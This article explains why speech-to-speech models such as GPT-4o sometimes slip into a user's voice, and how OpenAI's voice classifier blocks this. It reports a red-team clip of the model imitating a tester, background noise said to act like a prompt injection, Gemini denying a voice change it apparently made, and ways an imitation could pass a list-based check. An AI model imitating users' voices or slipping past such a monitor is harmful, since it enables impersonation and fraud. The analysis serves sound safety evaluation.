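# Classifiers that stop speech models from imitating users' or unauthorized voices

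## How a speech model gets its voice and why it can change to another

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio itself, without passing text to a separate speech synthesizer. It generates the sound of a voice together with the words, so it can in principle speak in any voice it has heard, including the user's. Developers usually want it to keep to a preset voice, which they choose in advance and often record with a paid actor. OpenAI calls output in any other voice "unauthorized voice generation", whether a user asked for it or it happened by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on its GPT-4o model, mentions "rare instances" in testing where the model imitated the user without being asked. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to speak in preset voices and added a voice classifier, a separate program that checks the voice as the model generates audio and blocks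 the output if the voice isn't a preset one.

### From a chain of programs to a single model

Older voice assistants are unlikely to have this fault. They run three programs in sequence, called a cascade: a speech recognizer transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesizer reads it aloud. The synthesizer receives only text, so it has no access to the user's voice, and it speaks in a fixed voice set by the developer.

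Developers replaced the cascade because it is slow and loses information. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) report in *Moshi* that its typical delay is several seconds, while the average gap between speakers in human conversation is 230 milliseconds. Converting speech to text also removes emotion, accent and background sound. GPT-4o avoids this conversion by using one neural network to process all its inputs and outputs, and it answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe OpenAI's move from cascades to speech-to-speech models that wait for their turn, and then to GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, which listens and speaks continuously. Without a separate synthesizer, the voice is part of what the model predicts rather than a setting.

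### How sound becomes something a language model can continue

A language model predicts the next token, an item from a finite list, from the tokens before it. Sound doesn't come in tokens, so a second network, called a neural codec, converts it into them. OpenAI released GPT-4o without a technical description of how it encodes sound, so open models are the best guide. The clearest example is Moshi, a model from the research laboratory Kyutai that can listen and speak at the same time.

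Moshi's codec takes in 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and groups them into 12.5 frames, each 80 milliseconds long. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), which adapts Moshi to Japanese, explains that each frame becomes eight audio tokens. A second of speech therefore becomes 100 tokens. The first token of a frame mostly carries what the speaker is saying, and the other seven carry how it sounds. The codec picks the tokens in order, each encoding what the earlier ones left out, and a decoder can turn all eight back into sound.

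Not every kind of audio token preserves the voice. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a survey of the field, distinguish phonetic tokens, which resemble the sounds of a language and shed much of the speaker's identity, from codec tokens, which exist to reconstruct the original recording and so keep it. (Other papers call phonetic tokens "semantic".)

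An early experiment at Google shows how sharp the division can be. Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, trained a model on tokens h₁, h₂, and so on, to maximize the probability of each given all the earlier ones:

p(h₁, …, h_T) = p(h₁) × p(h₂ | h₁) × … × p(h_T | h₁, …, h_{T−1})

They also trained a classifier to tell 291 speakers apart. First they gave AudioLM only the semantic tokens of a real recording and had it generate the acoustic ones. The output kept the words, but the classifier identified the original speaker in just 3.2% of cases, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Then they gave AudioLM both kinds of token for three seconds of speech and had it continue for seven more. The classifier identified the speaker in 92.6% of these cases, although AudioLM's training data hadn't included any of the speakers. In another experiment, a model trained on acoustic tokens alone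 produced babble in the right voice.

AudioLM learned to imitate voices without being told to. In its training recordings, the person speaking at one moment was usually still speaking at the next, so keeping the same voice improved its predictions. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) reports the same ability in a newer and larger model, which continues a short clip while preserving the speaker's identity and rhythm and the room's acoustics.

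### One exchange, step by step

Before the user speaks, the session needs a reference voice that all later output should match. OpenAI places a sample of this voice in GPT-4o's system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. In *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) describe a more detailed method for a model that NVIDIA built on Moshi. They feed a short speech sample into the channel that normally holds the model's own speech, as if the model had just said it, while a steady tone fills the user's channel. The model then continues speaking in the sample's voice.

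Roy and colleagues used speaker embeddings to measure how well this works. These are lists of numbers that a program computes from speech so that clips of the same person lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. PersonaPlex's speech scored 0.57 against the sample it was meant to follow, while Moshi, which has a fixed voice, scored 0.10. The extra training behind this difference took six hours on eight processors, and a quarter of the training data was enough to reach 0.54. This suggests that Moshi already had the capacity to take a voice from context after its general training, and that the extra training mainly brought it out.

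Next the user speaks, and the codec turns this speech into tokens too. In a turn-based model, those tokens join the same sequence as the reference sample. Moshi instead keeps the user's audio and its own in parallel streams. *RetroThinker* (2026) explains that at each 80-millisecond step, a large network processes the user's audio, the model's own audio and a running transcript of the model's speech, and predicts the next piece of transcript. A smaller network uses the large network's output to predict the eight audio tokens of the reply, which the decoder turns into sound. The model's new tokens then become part of the input for the next step.

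Once the user has spoken, the context holds at least two voices. One is the reference voice, often present only in a short sample and the model's replies so far. The other is the user's, which may have been going for minutes. Both are represented by the same kind of token, so to produce the user's voice, the model would only have to choose different tokens from the list it already uses.

### Why the user's voice is an available continuation

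The account so far rests on published designs and measurements. Applying it to GPT-4o's accidental imitations is an inference, though a well-supported one. A model that has learned to continue voices from its context has two to choose from, the user's and the one in the system message's sample, and it learns which to use through further training. OpenAI says that in all of this later audio training, the correct answer was in the sample's voice. Such training makes that voice far more probable, but the model can still produce the user's.

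Two features of generation would make it unsurprising for a model to slip into another voice occasionally. The model normally draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes draws an unlikely one. Each token also becomes context for the next, so a few tokens in the wrong voice make more of them likelier. A slip could also begin with a mistake about whose turn it is. A recorded conversation continues with the other person's next line as naturally as with a reply, and a model that predicts that line would predict it in the other person's voice. The next section discusses a red-team recording, released by OpenAI with the system card, that bears on this possibility.

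The system card says that OpenAI tested its classifier on clips including some where the model "used a voice from the prompt as part of its completion", which closely fits this explanation. But the company has published no analysis of what happens inside GPT-4o when it changes voice, and other causes, such as unusual noise in the input, may contribute.

Not every speech model copies the voice it hears. In *Speak Your Mind*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025) gave four models clips of three to five seconds and asked for a continuation in the same voice. SpeechGPT always answered in one female voice and the basic version of SpiritLM in one male voice, contradicting the results both models' developers had reported. A more expressive version of SpiritLM kept to a female-sounding voice and only lowered its pitch for men. Only VAE-GSLM fully reproduced different speakers, with average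 similarities of 0.50 for men and 0.57 for women, but it produced a continuation for only 53% of the clips. The choice of tokens is a likely reason the models differed. A model that receives only phonetic tokens has little information about the speaker's voice to copy, so its decoder has to supply a voice from elsewhere.

So the risk arises in designs that carry detailed sound from input to output, which also preserve tone and emotion best. Such systems are known to lose track of a voice. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026) notes that recent dialogue-generation models still confuse speakers and that the sound of a voice still drifts over time.

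### How much of the speaker stays inside the model

If the continuation account is right, information about the user's identity should persist inside the network, not only in its input. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this for Moshi and SALM-Duplex, another full-duplex model. They were concerned with privacy, so they tested whether someone with access to a model's hidden states, the numbers each layer passes to the next, could work out who had been speaking.

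The researchers played recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud, into each model and saved the hidden states. They then trained a speaker verification program on these states to decide whether two stretches of speech come from the same person. They measured its performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. This ranges from 0% for perfect recognition to 50% for guessing, so a low rate means that the hidden states retain much of the speaker's identity. The researchers ran SALM-Duplex twice, once with an encoder that turns the user's speech into codec-like tokens and once with its original encoder, which came from speech recognition and outputs continuous values.

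| Model and input encoder | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, tokens | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| SALM-Duplex, tokens | 7.5% | 14.0% | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| SALM-Duplex, speech-recognition encoder | 24.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% |

How much of the user's voice reaches the language model depends largely on the encoder. An encoder trained to recognize words discards much of the voice, while one trained to reconstruct sound lets it through. The speaker's identity then fades from layer to layer in SALM-Duplex but hardly fades at all in Moshi. The small network that chooses Moshi's audio tokens works from the last layer's output, so the user's identity is still present when the model determines how its reply will sound. Kuzmin and colleagues also found that a speaker became much easier to identify over the first few turns of a conversation.

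These figures measure how well an outside program recognizes the speaker, not how much the models imitate the speaker. The two can differ widely. Moshi has the strongest trace of the speaker in this test, yet Roy and colleagues class it among the models with a fixed voice. The study supports only the narrower point that the models contain information about the speaker that they could use for imitation. The test also used speech read aloud, which is more uniform than conversation, and the SALM-Duplex results come from the researchers' modified rebuild of that model.

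Kuzmin and colleagues then tried disguising the user's voice before it reached the language model. The equal error rate rose from 6.4% to 36.9% for Moshi and from 11.2% to 41.0% for the token version of SALM-Duplex. In principle the same step would guard against imitation, since a model cannot copy a voice it never receives, but the study did not test this. The disguise also delayed Moshi's first response from 0.50 to 0.72 seconds and lowered the quality scores of its answers.

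### Voice Engine and the decision to use preset voices

OpenAI had dealt with voice copying before GPT-4o. In late 2022 it developed Voice Engine, a synthesizer of the older kind, which reads text aloud. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI disclosed in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that Voice Engine could produce natural speech closely resembling a speaker from a single 15-second sample.

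OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (7 June 2024) describes how the model generates speech in a particular voice. The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the most probable sounds a given speaker would make for a given text. To speak in a new voice, it takes a 15-second sample and its transcript, starts from random noise, and removes the noise step by step until the result is close to how that person would say the new text. It needs no further training on the person.

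OpenAI used this ability sparingly. Voice Engine powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and six preset voices for outside developers from November, all from professional actors. OpenAI offered custom voices only to a small group of partners, who had to agree not to impersonate anyone without consent and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It attributed its caution to "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" (quoted in FlowingData, 2024), and it wanted banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

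GPT-4o raised the same worry in a product meant for the general public. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 without audio output, citing "novel risks" of its audio abilities in an announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. In the post of 7 June, OpenAI promised that at general release GPT-4o would speak only in preset voices, because of new risks "particularly in voice generation". The system card of 8 August specified these risks as more fraud through impersonation and the spread of false information. Its example is a user who uploads a clip of a particular person and asks GPT-4o to make a speech in that person's voice.

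Those are reasons to stop people who want a copied voice. A model can also imitate a user by accident, and a rule that permits only preset voices covers that too. The rule also makes checking easier, because a program only has to check whether the voice matches the one the session should be using, without identifying the speaker.

### Scoring a voice classifier

Such a program can compute speaker embeddings for the output and the reference voice, and raise an alarm when their similarity falls below a set threshold. At any threshold, the program can miss a real change of voice or stop normal speech. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real voice changes that raise an alarm.

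Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model slips into a wrong voice in 20 of 1,000 conversations. The classifier raises 25 alarms, and 19 of them are correct. Its precision is 19 out of 25, or 0.76, and its recall is 19 out of 20, or 0.95. It also cuts off 6 of the 980 normal conversations, a false alarm rate of about 0.6%.

Precision depends on how common the fault is as well as on how good the classifier is. If the same 20 slips occurred among 10,000 conversations, a false alarm rate of 0.6% would produce about 61 false alarms alongside the 19 correct ones. Recall would still be 0.95, but precision would drop to about 0.24.

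## Reports of assistants speaking in the user's voice

Nobody outside the companies knows how often speech models start speaking in a user's voice. The public evidence from real conversations consists of a recording with a brief description from OpenAI and a few complaints from users of Google's assistant, Gemini. These reports need careful reading because several faults can make an assistant sound like the user.

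### The GPT-4o red team and its recording

OpenAI's recording comes from a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave before its release. OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They tested successive versions of GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, 10 people tested unfinished versions in single-turn exchanges. In the second, 30 people tested versions with the first safeguards, and in the third, 65 people tested later candidates in longer conversations. These three phases used an internal tool. In the last phase, 65 people spoke to the final candidates in real time through ChatGPT's iPhone app, much as customers would.

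In the recording, the model says "No!" and then continues the sentence in what OpenAI calls "a similar sounding voice" to the tester's. The German technology site heise's article *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* notes that listeners can compare the two voices because the tester speaks at the start of the clip. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature, now I'm terrified* reports that the model began its answer in a male voice and changed voices partway through.

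The clip is a short excerpt from a longer conversation, and it doesn't establish whether the model was continuing the tester's sentence or its own. If it was continuing the tester's, it had probably started generating the tester's turn, whereas if it was continuing its own, only the voice changed. Laptop Mag's description better fits the second explanation, though a model could also start generating the user's turn halfway through an answer.

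OpenAI doesn't say in which phase of testing the imitation happened. This matters because an imitation in the iPhone app in June would reveal much more about the product than one by an unfinished model in March. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the voice classifier was running at the time, and it gives no measurement of how closely the voice resembled the tester's.

### Background noise as an explanation

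OpenAI offers a partial explanation in a footnote that appears only in the web edition of the system card. The company "correlated some instances" of imitation with short, often inaudible messages from the user. People often produce these when they cough or are in noisy places, such as when using the model hands-free while driving. OpenAI adds that spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and that those turns are more often cut short or malformed.

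heise reports a stronger explanation from the American technology site Ars Technica, which suspected that background noise had worked like a prompt injection, an input that makes a model disregard its developer's instructions. On this account, the noise overrode the authorized voice sample in the system message, and the model imitated the user's voice instead. OpenAI's footnote supports a link with noise in some cases, but it doesn't mention the sample losing its effect or connect noise to the published clip. The claim that noise overrode the sample is therefore a reporter's interpretation. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model emulates the user’s voice in a noisy background* also goes beyond the footnote by presenting noise as the cause OpenAI had identified, when the company had claimed only a correlation.

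The model may have lost track of whose turn it was, which would explain the footnote at least as well as displacement of the voice sample. An inaudible or broken-off message gives the model little to answer, and one likely continuation of a broken-off turn is the rest of that turn in the same person's voice. In that case, the model should say something the user might have said next, whereas if the voice sample had lost its effect, the model should still answer the user, but in the wrong voice.

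OpenAI could test this by replaying the same conversations with clean speech, with added noise and with the user's turns cut short, then counting the imitations in each condition. It has not published such a test or reported how many noisy messages received a normal reply. Without that number, readers can't tell from the correlation how much noise raises the risk.

Windows Central also reports that an OpenAI spokesman told the news site TechCrunch that the company had added a "system-level mitigation", and concludes that the model no longer has the problem. But OpenAI says the weakness "still exists" in the model, and that the classifier ends the conversation when it appears.

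### Two reports about Gemini

The most direct report of imitation in a released product concerns Gemini, but it is second-hand. Workalizer's *Gemini's Voice Glitch* is an undated summary of a post on Google's support forum, written by a company that sells usage dashboards for Google's office software. According to the summary, Gemini's voice abruptly became a perfect replica of the user's during a conversation, and spaces between words began to disappear from the on-screen text. When the user pointed out the change, the normal voice returned and Gemini responded that it couldn't do such a thing. The user said this happened only once and was impossible to reproduce.

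A forum expert called Fred SR replied that Google does not clone users' voices. He thought the cause was almost certainly a fault in the audio buffer, which briefly holds sound while the app processes it, or in echo cancellation, which is meant to keep the loudspeaker's sound out of the microphone signal. He believed the app had played the microphone's input through the loudspeaker instead of Gemini's reply. To him, the missing spaces seemed to confirm a temporary processing fault.

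This is plausible, and an ordinary playback fault is a simpler explanation than imitation. But playback can return only words that the user has spoken, so it can't explain the voice if it answered a question. If the voice repeated the question, playback is much more likely than imitation. The user insisted that the voice was not a recording, but Workalizer doesn't report what it said. The missing spaces don't help to distinguish the two explanations, since a model that was generating faulty output might garble text as well as sound. Gemini's denial doesn't help either, because a model can confidently describe its abilities without any record of how it produced the earlier audio.

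Workalizer's *Addressing Gemini's Spooky Voice Glitch* summarizes a second thread, which has a Turkish title. The user who started it complained of a "horrifying human voice" that was sometimes muffled and sometimes attributed actions to the user. They also reported that Gemini ended conversations abruptly or failed to respond. The summary does not indicate that the user recognized the voice as their own. Fred SR again attributed the voice to playback of the user's own speech, which he called a known glitch, and attributed the muffling to audio compression. His diagnosis fits this case less well, unless the user misheard, because an echo would not normally attribute actions to the person whose speech it repeats.

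Fred SR's standing is also uncertain. Workalizer calls him a "Google expert" in one summary and a "community expert" in the other, and cites no finding by Google's engineers. In the second thread, he gave users exact wording to send to Google that names "audio buffer misdirection" as the fault. Anyone who copies it submits his diagnosis instead of a description of what they heard, so even many such reports wouldn't independently confirm the diagnosis.

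### Gradual drift and other changes of voice

An assistant's voice can also change without coming any closer to the user's. In the 2026 thread *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* on Google's developer forum, a developer using that model to read text aloud complained that the volume and quality fell and the voice gradually changed from around the one-minute mark, and often earlier. The developer had seen this on every such request since the model's launch. Someone replying on Google's behalf apologized and said the engineering team was investigating.

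This is a clear example of drift, because the developer was supplying text to read and the context presumably contained no user's voice to copy. A likely cause is that small departures from the preset voice build up as the model continues from its own output, though nobody in the thread confirmed this.

9to5Google describes a similar change in Gemini Live, the assistant's spoken mode. After a reset, the chosen accent held for a while, then slowly became a hybrid that sounded Australian at times and more like standard American at others. This would be evidence of imitation only if the voice were moving toward the user's own, though a user might reasonably find the change alarming.

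Some strange voices involve neither imitation nor drift. In the forum thread *Voice_name is not working for "gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview"*, a developer reported that the model ignored the selected preset and answered in a different voice each time. Landymore's *ChatGPT Suddenly Starts Speaking in Terrifying Demon Voice* describes a Reddit user's complaint that ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode had turned "into a demon", which sounds like distortion.

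### How to tell imitation, echo and drift apart

An investigator would want to know what the voice said, what audio the company's server sent, and what the user's microphone recorded.

| Fault | Words in the strange voice | Audio from the server | Comparison with the microphone recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Usually new words that the user never spoke | Contains a voice like the user's | Similar voice, different sound wave |
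| Echo in the app | Only words the user has spoken | Normal reply or silence | Same sound wave after a delay |
| Drift | The assistant's reply | Preset voice that changes gradually | No match |

The simplest evidence of imitation is an assistant using the user's voice to say words the user has not said, and a recording made on a second phone would be enough to capture this. When the voice repeats what the user has just said, it is harder to tell whether the model is imitating the user or the system is playing back the user's audio. An investigator can shift the recording of the user in time against the recording of the assistant and look for a delay at which the sound waves line up. Playback should match closely at one delay, apart from the effects of compression, while newly generated speech would differ in its exact timing and pitch.

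The server's audio shows whether the fault arose before the sound reached the user's device. A second developer in the *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* thread checked this audio for a related problem, replies that ran far too long. In one case, the raw audio was about 186 seconds long before playback, which ruled out the loudspeaker and the playback software as the cause. Further trials suggested that the cause was the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. With the temperature set to zero, 4 of 11 attempts failed, three with overlong audio and one with no audio. With the setting left unchanged, all 28 attempts succeeded. The same check could help test a claim of imitation, but a server might also send a user's own audio back by mistake, so investigators would still need to compare the server's audio with the microphone recording.

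Users may be able to get some of this evidence themselves. Android Central's *Google rolls out new Gemini Live experience with saved audio recordings* quotes a Reddit user who found raw recordings of their own speech, including background noise, on Gemini's activity page. Those recordings would provide the microphone side of the comparison. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced that from 31 July 2026 supported audio from its new voice models carries SynthID, a watermark that OpenAI's public verification tool can detect. Finding the watermark in a suspicious voice would be strong evidence that a model generated it, but a missing watermark would prove little, because not all audio carries one and a recording made through a loudspeaker might not preserve it.

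### Why the reports don't give a rate

OpenAI's recording shows that a version of GPT-4o could take on a voice like the user's without being asked. The Gemini reports are weaker evidence, since playback may explain them. Neither source gives a rate, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of imitations or the number of conversations in which they could have happened, both of which are needed to calculate one. OpenAI calls the imitations "rare", which could mean very different rates because the testers used several versions of the model and were looking for faults.

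A rare fault that a large red team could easily miss might still affect many people after release. If a model imitated its user in one conversation out of 100,000, a hundred testers who each held 100 conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of hearing it. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

Most of OpenAI's automated tests couldn't fill this gap. OpenAI used a synthesizer to turn written test questions into speech and generally scored only the text of GPT-4o's replies, except where a test concerned the audio itself. The text doesn't show whether a reply was in the wrong voice. OpenAI also acknowledges that synthetic questions may not represent background noise or several people talking at once, and noise is one of the conditions it links to imitation in its footnote.

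First-hand reports of the released ChatGPT speaking in a user's voice are hard to find, although users had a long time to make them. Willison (2026) notes that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until GPT-Live replaced it in July 2026. Reports may be scarce because the classifier works, since a user whose conversation it cut off might never hear the imitation. The fault may also have become rarer in the final model, or users may have noticed something odd and never posted about it. Forum posts can also make the fault seem more common than it is, because people write about a frightening voice and not about the thousands of ordinary replies before it.

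To estimate the rate, a developer would have to count the classifier's alarms in real use, check how many were correct, and look for missed cases in a random sample of the remaining conversations. The system card does not report such a count.

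## OpenAI's voice classifier and the company's own test of it

OpenAI trains GPT-4o to favor the permitted voice and also runs a voice classifier outside the model. OpenAI reported in the system card that the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice in an internal test and that about 1 alarm in 25 was false. The company hasn't published the details of the test needed to judge how well the classifier protects real conversations or how many it interrupts for no reason.

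### From training to an ended conversation

In post-training, the stage that follows GPT-4o's general training, OpenAI gives the model example conversations, each with an "ideal completion", the answer the model should learn to give in the voice of the sample in the system message. OpenAI hasn't published the formula it used, but the standard method adjusts a model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

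loss = −[log p(y₁ | v, u) + log p(y₂ | v, u, y₁) + …]

Here v is the voice sample, u is the user's speech, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the audio tokens of the ideal completion. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to those tokens, which leaves less probability for the same words in the user's voice.

Advanced Voice Mode depends on GPT-4o's ability to copy a voice. OpenAI says it uses the model's ability to generate voices to produce the ones in the product. Following the voice sample in the system message takes much the same skill as imitating a user.

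OpenAI used the same training to teach the model to speak only in preset voices, by using those voices in the ideal completions. This step does not prevent the model from generating another voice.

The classifier checks the audio during generation to stop the model from speaking in an unauthorized voice. OpenAI's moderation of harmful language in spoken answers couldn't do this, because it works on transcripts, and the "No!" in the red-team recording isn't harmful language.

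OpenAI doesn't explain why the system blocks the output and ends the conversation when the classifier flags a voice, instead of generating the answer again. One plausible reason is that the wrong voice would otherwise stay in the context and make a repeat more likely. Ending the conversation makes a false alarm more disruptive, because the user loses the whole exchange instead of one sentence. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it holds audio back until the classifier has checked it, so a user might hear part of an imitation before the system cuts it off.

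### An approved list or one chosen voice

OpenAI describes the classifier's task in two ways. In one sentence of the system card, it says the classifier detects a voice "different from our approved list". In the next, it says the system blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match "the chosen preset voice". The difference matters if a session starts in one preset voice and slips into another, because only a check against the chosen voice would block the output.

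In its launch announcement for Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI said it had trained the model to speak only in "the four preset voices" and built systems to block outputs "that differ from those voices", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT advanced voice mode on mobile*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice features launching today* dates the announcement to 30 July, nine days before the system card.

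OpenAI's test, however, fits the stricter rule, because it counted speech in other system voices as a deviation. In a footnote, OpenAI defines the system voice as one of the predefined voices and adds that the model should produce audio only in that voice. In another footnote, in the web edition, it calls the program a "speaker match classifier". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes evaluations designed to detect "deviations from the reference voice". The classifier OpenAI tested therefore probably compared the output with one chosen voice, and "approved list" may just be a loose description of the same check.

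The difference also affects how easily an imitation could pass. A longer list gives users more choice, but it weakens a list check because an imitation can pass by resembling any voice on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random person's voice has a 1% chance of being close enough to any given preset to pass as it. Then 1% of imitations would pass a check against one chosen voice, about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴) would pass a check against a list of four unrelated voices, and about 8.6% would pass a check against nine.

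A developer later reported the kind of fault that only the stricter check would catch. In the forum thread *Voice setting not applied consistently despite correct session.update sequence*, the developer said that gpt-realtime-mini, a newer OpenAI model, sometimes answered in a male voice instead of the requested preset, "marin", even though the server had confirmed the setting each time. The developer thought the male voice was probably another preset, "echo". This is one unverified report about a different model, and it doesn't establish whether a voice classifier was running. If one was, it missed the change, accepted any voice on a list, or received the wrong reference voice from the server.

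### The published results

OpenAI gives the classifier's precision and recall "over a conversation". The last column of this table follows from the precision.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

"Over a conversation" probably means that each conversation counted once, however many times the classifier checked it. That makes high recall easier to reach, because the classifier can miss a voice change at one check and still catch it at the next. It also means the wrong voice could speak for some time before the alarm, even with a recall of 1.0.

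OpenAI doesn't disclose the classifier's architecture, how much audio it checks at a time, the similarity threshold for an alarm, or the number of conversations in the test. A threshold that requires a very close match to the preset voice would catch nearly every imitation, but it would also stop the preset voice when it laughs, whispers or sounds hoarse. Without results at several thresholds, an outsider can't judge how well the classifier separates imitations from normal variation in the preset voice.

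The company also claims to catch "100% of meaningful deviations" without defining "meaningful". The word could reasonably exclude changes too short or slight for a listener to notice, but it could also exclude gradual drift, or an imitation of a user who happens to sound like the preset. Most importantly, OpenAI doesn't say how or when it decided which clips counted. The 100% figure is a real measurement if listeners labeled the deviations before the classifier ran, but it is partly circular if someone reviewed the misses afterwards and judged them too slight to matter.

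### What was in the test

OpenAI lists three sources of deviating speech: samples in other system voices, clips in which the model answered in a voice from the prompt, and "an assortment of human samples". Some of these are more informative than others about accidental imitation.

The clips with a voice from the prompt are the most relevant because they contain the fault. They may also have been the hardest to collect, since OpenAI saw the fault only rarely. The company could have deliberately provoked more cases. It says it sometimes used red-teaming findings to generate synthetic data, but it doesn't say whether it did so here.

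The samples in other system voices test whether the classifier can tell the presets apart. This is probably an easier task, since a developer offering a choice of voices has good reason to make them sound different. The four launch voices also allow only 12 combinations of a reference voice and a wrong preset. A thousand clips would repeat those combinations many times and provide little evidence of how the classifier handles unfamiliar voices.

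Human samples add variety, but they could make the test easier for reasons unrelated to the speaker's identity. A recording of a person usually carries traces of the microphone and room, while GPT-4o's output has its own artifacts. A classifier could learn to reject anything that sounds like a recording, and it would then score well on human samples even if it were poor at recognizing a copied voice in GPT-4o's output. OpenAI could rule this out by reporting recall separately for each source, but it gives only the combined figure.

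It is also unclear whether OpenAI tested the classifier on material used to build it. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-team data informed both the safeguards and the evaluations for this fault. This is a sensible use of scarce examples, but a classifier usually does better on speakers and recordings from its training data. Developers normally prevent this by testing on speakers who are not in that data. Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor the system card says whether OpenAI did so.

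### How many misses a perfect score allows

A classifier can catch every deviation in a test and still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n independent deviations is (1 − m)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask which value of m would make a perfect score only 5% likely, and treat that value as the upper limit of what the test allows:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

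The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A perfect score on 30 deviations is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%. The limit falls to about 1% with 300 deviations and about 0.1% with 3,000. OpenAI hasn't published the number of deviations it tested, so readers can't calculate the limit for its classifier.

Even a large n could be misleading if most of the deviations were easy to detect. Suppose that, of 1,000 deviations in the test, 950 were other presets and human recordings and 50 were imitations of the user. The limit would be 0.3% for the whole set but 3/50, or 6%, for imitations alone. The calculation also assumes that the clips are independent. Fifty clips of the same five people provide much less evidence than clips of fifty people, because a classifier that flags someone's voice once will probably flag it again.

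None of this is evidence that the classifier misses many imitations. Its true miss rate could be zero or close to it.

### What a precision of 0.96 means in use

OpenAI's precision of 0.96 would hold in real use only if voice changes were as common there as in the test. If a share d of the test conversations deviated, and the classifier caught them all, its precision P implies this false alarm rate f among normal conversations:

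f = d/(1 − d) × (1 − P)/P

If half of the test conversations deviated, the first fraction is 1 and f is 0.04/0.96, or about 4.2%. If one conversation in 10,000 deviates in real use, a million conversations would contain 100 deviations and 999,900 normal conversations, and the classifier would wrongly cut off about 41,700 of the normal ones. If the test had instead contained deviations at that same rate, the same precision would imply only about 4 false cut-offs per million conversations.

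| Share of test conversations that deviated | Implied false alarm rate | False cut-offs per million real conversations | Precision in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | about 41,700 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.46% | about 4,600 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.042% | about 420 | 0.19 |
| 0.01% | 0.0004% | about 4 | 0.96 |

All four rows fit OpenAI's published precision and recall for English, yet the number of wrongly interrupted users varies by a factor of 10,000. If 96% of the test conversations had deviated, a program that always raised an alarm would also have scored a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0. OpenAI's classifier clearly doesn't do that, because the product would be unusable.

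The last row is the least likely. At one deviation in 10,000 conversations, OpenAI would have needed about a million conversations to include 100 deviations, so it almost certainly used a test with a much higher share of deviations. The first row is also doubtful, because a false alarm rate of 4.2% would end one normal conversation in 24. Users would notice that quickly, and OpenAI mentions needless disconnections only for languages other than English. The real rate for English may therefore lie between these extremes. The test may also have contained unusually difficult normal speech, in which case the classifier would raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than the test implies.

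Even a low rate matters when a service has many users. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. Dictation only transcribes speech, so fewer of them hear a generated voice. A service with 10 million spoken conversations a week would wrongly end about 417,000 of them at the rate in the first row, and about 4,200 at the rate in the third.

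The length of the test conversations matters too, since every check is another chance of a false alarm. If a test conversation involved 100 checks with independent errors, a false alarm rate of 4.2% per conversation would correspond to about 0.043% per check. In a conversation ten times as long, the same classifier would raise a false alarm about 35% of the time. Errors at neighboring checks are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but short test conversations would still understate the false alarm rate for people who talk for an hour.

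### Conversations in other languages

OpenAI admits its system may wrongly cut off conversations in languages other than English. The company calls this "a product quality and usability issue" and says it is working on it. According to the web edition of the system card, red-team recordings in several languages helped the company find that the classifier performed differently between languages.

The classifier raises about 26% more false alarms per correct alarm in other languages than in English. The ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, in other languages and 0.04/0.96, or 0.042, in English. The published precision figures, 0.95 and 0.96, differ only slightly because most alarms are correct in both cases. This comparison assumes that deviations were equally common in both parts of the test.

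The 26% increase is uncertain because the precision figures are rounded. A precision of 0.96 could be anything from 0.955 to 0.965, and 0.95 anything from 0.945 to 0.955, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%. A difference of 0.01 would also be hard to distinguish from chance unless each part of the test produced roughly 3,300 alarms. OpenAI's admission is therefore better evidence of a problem than the table is.

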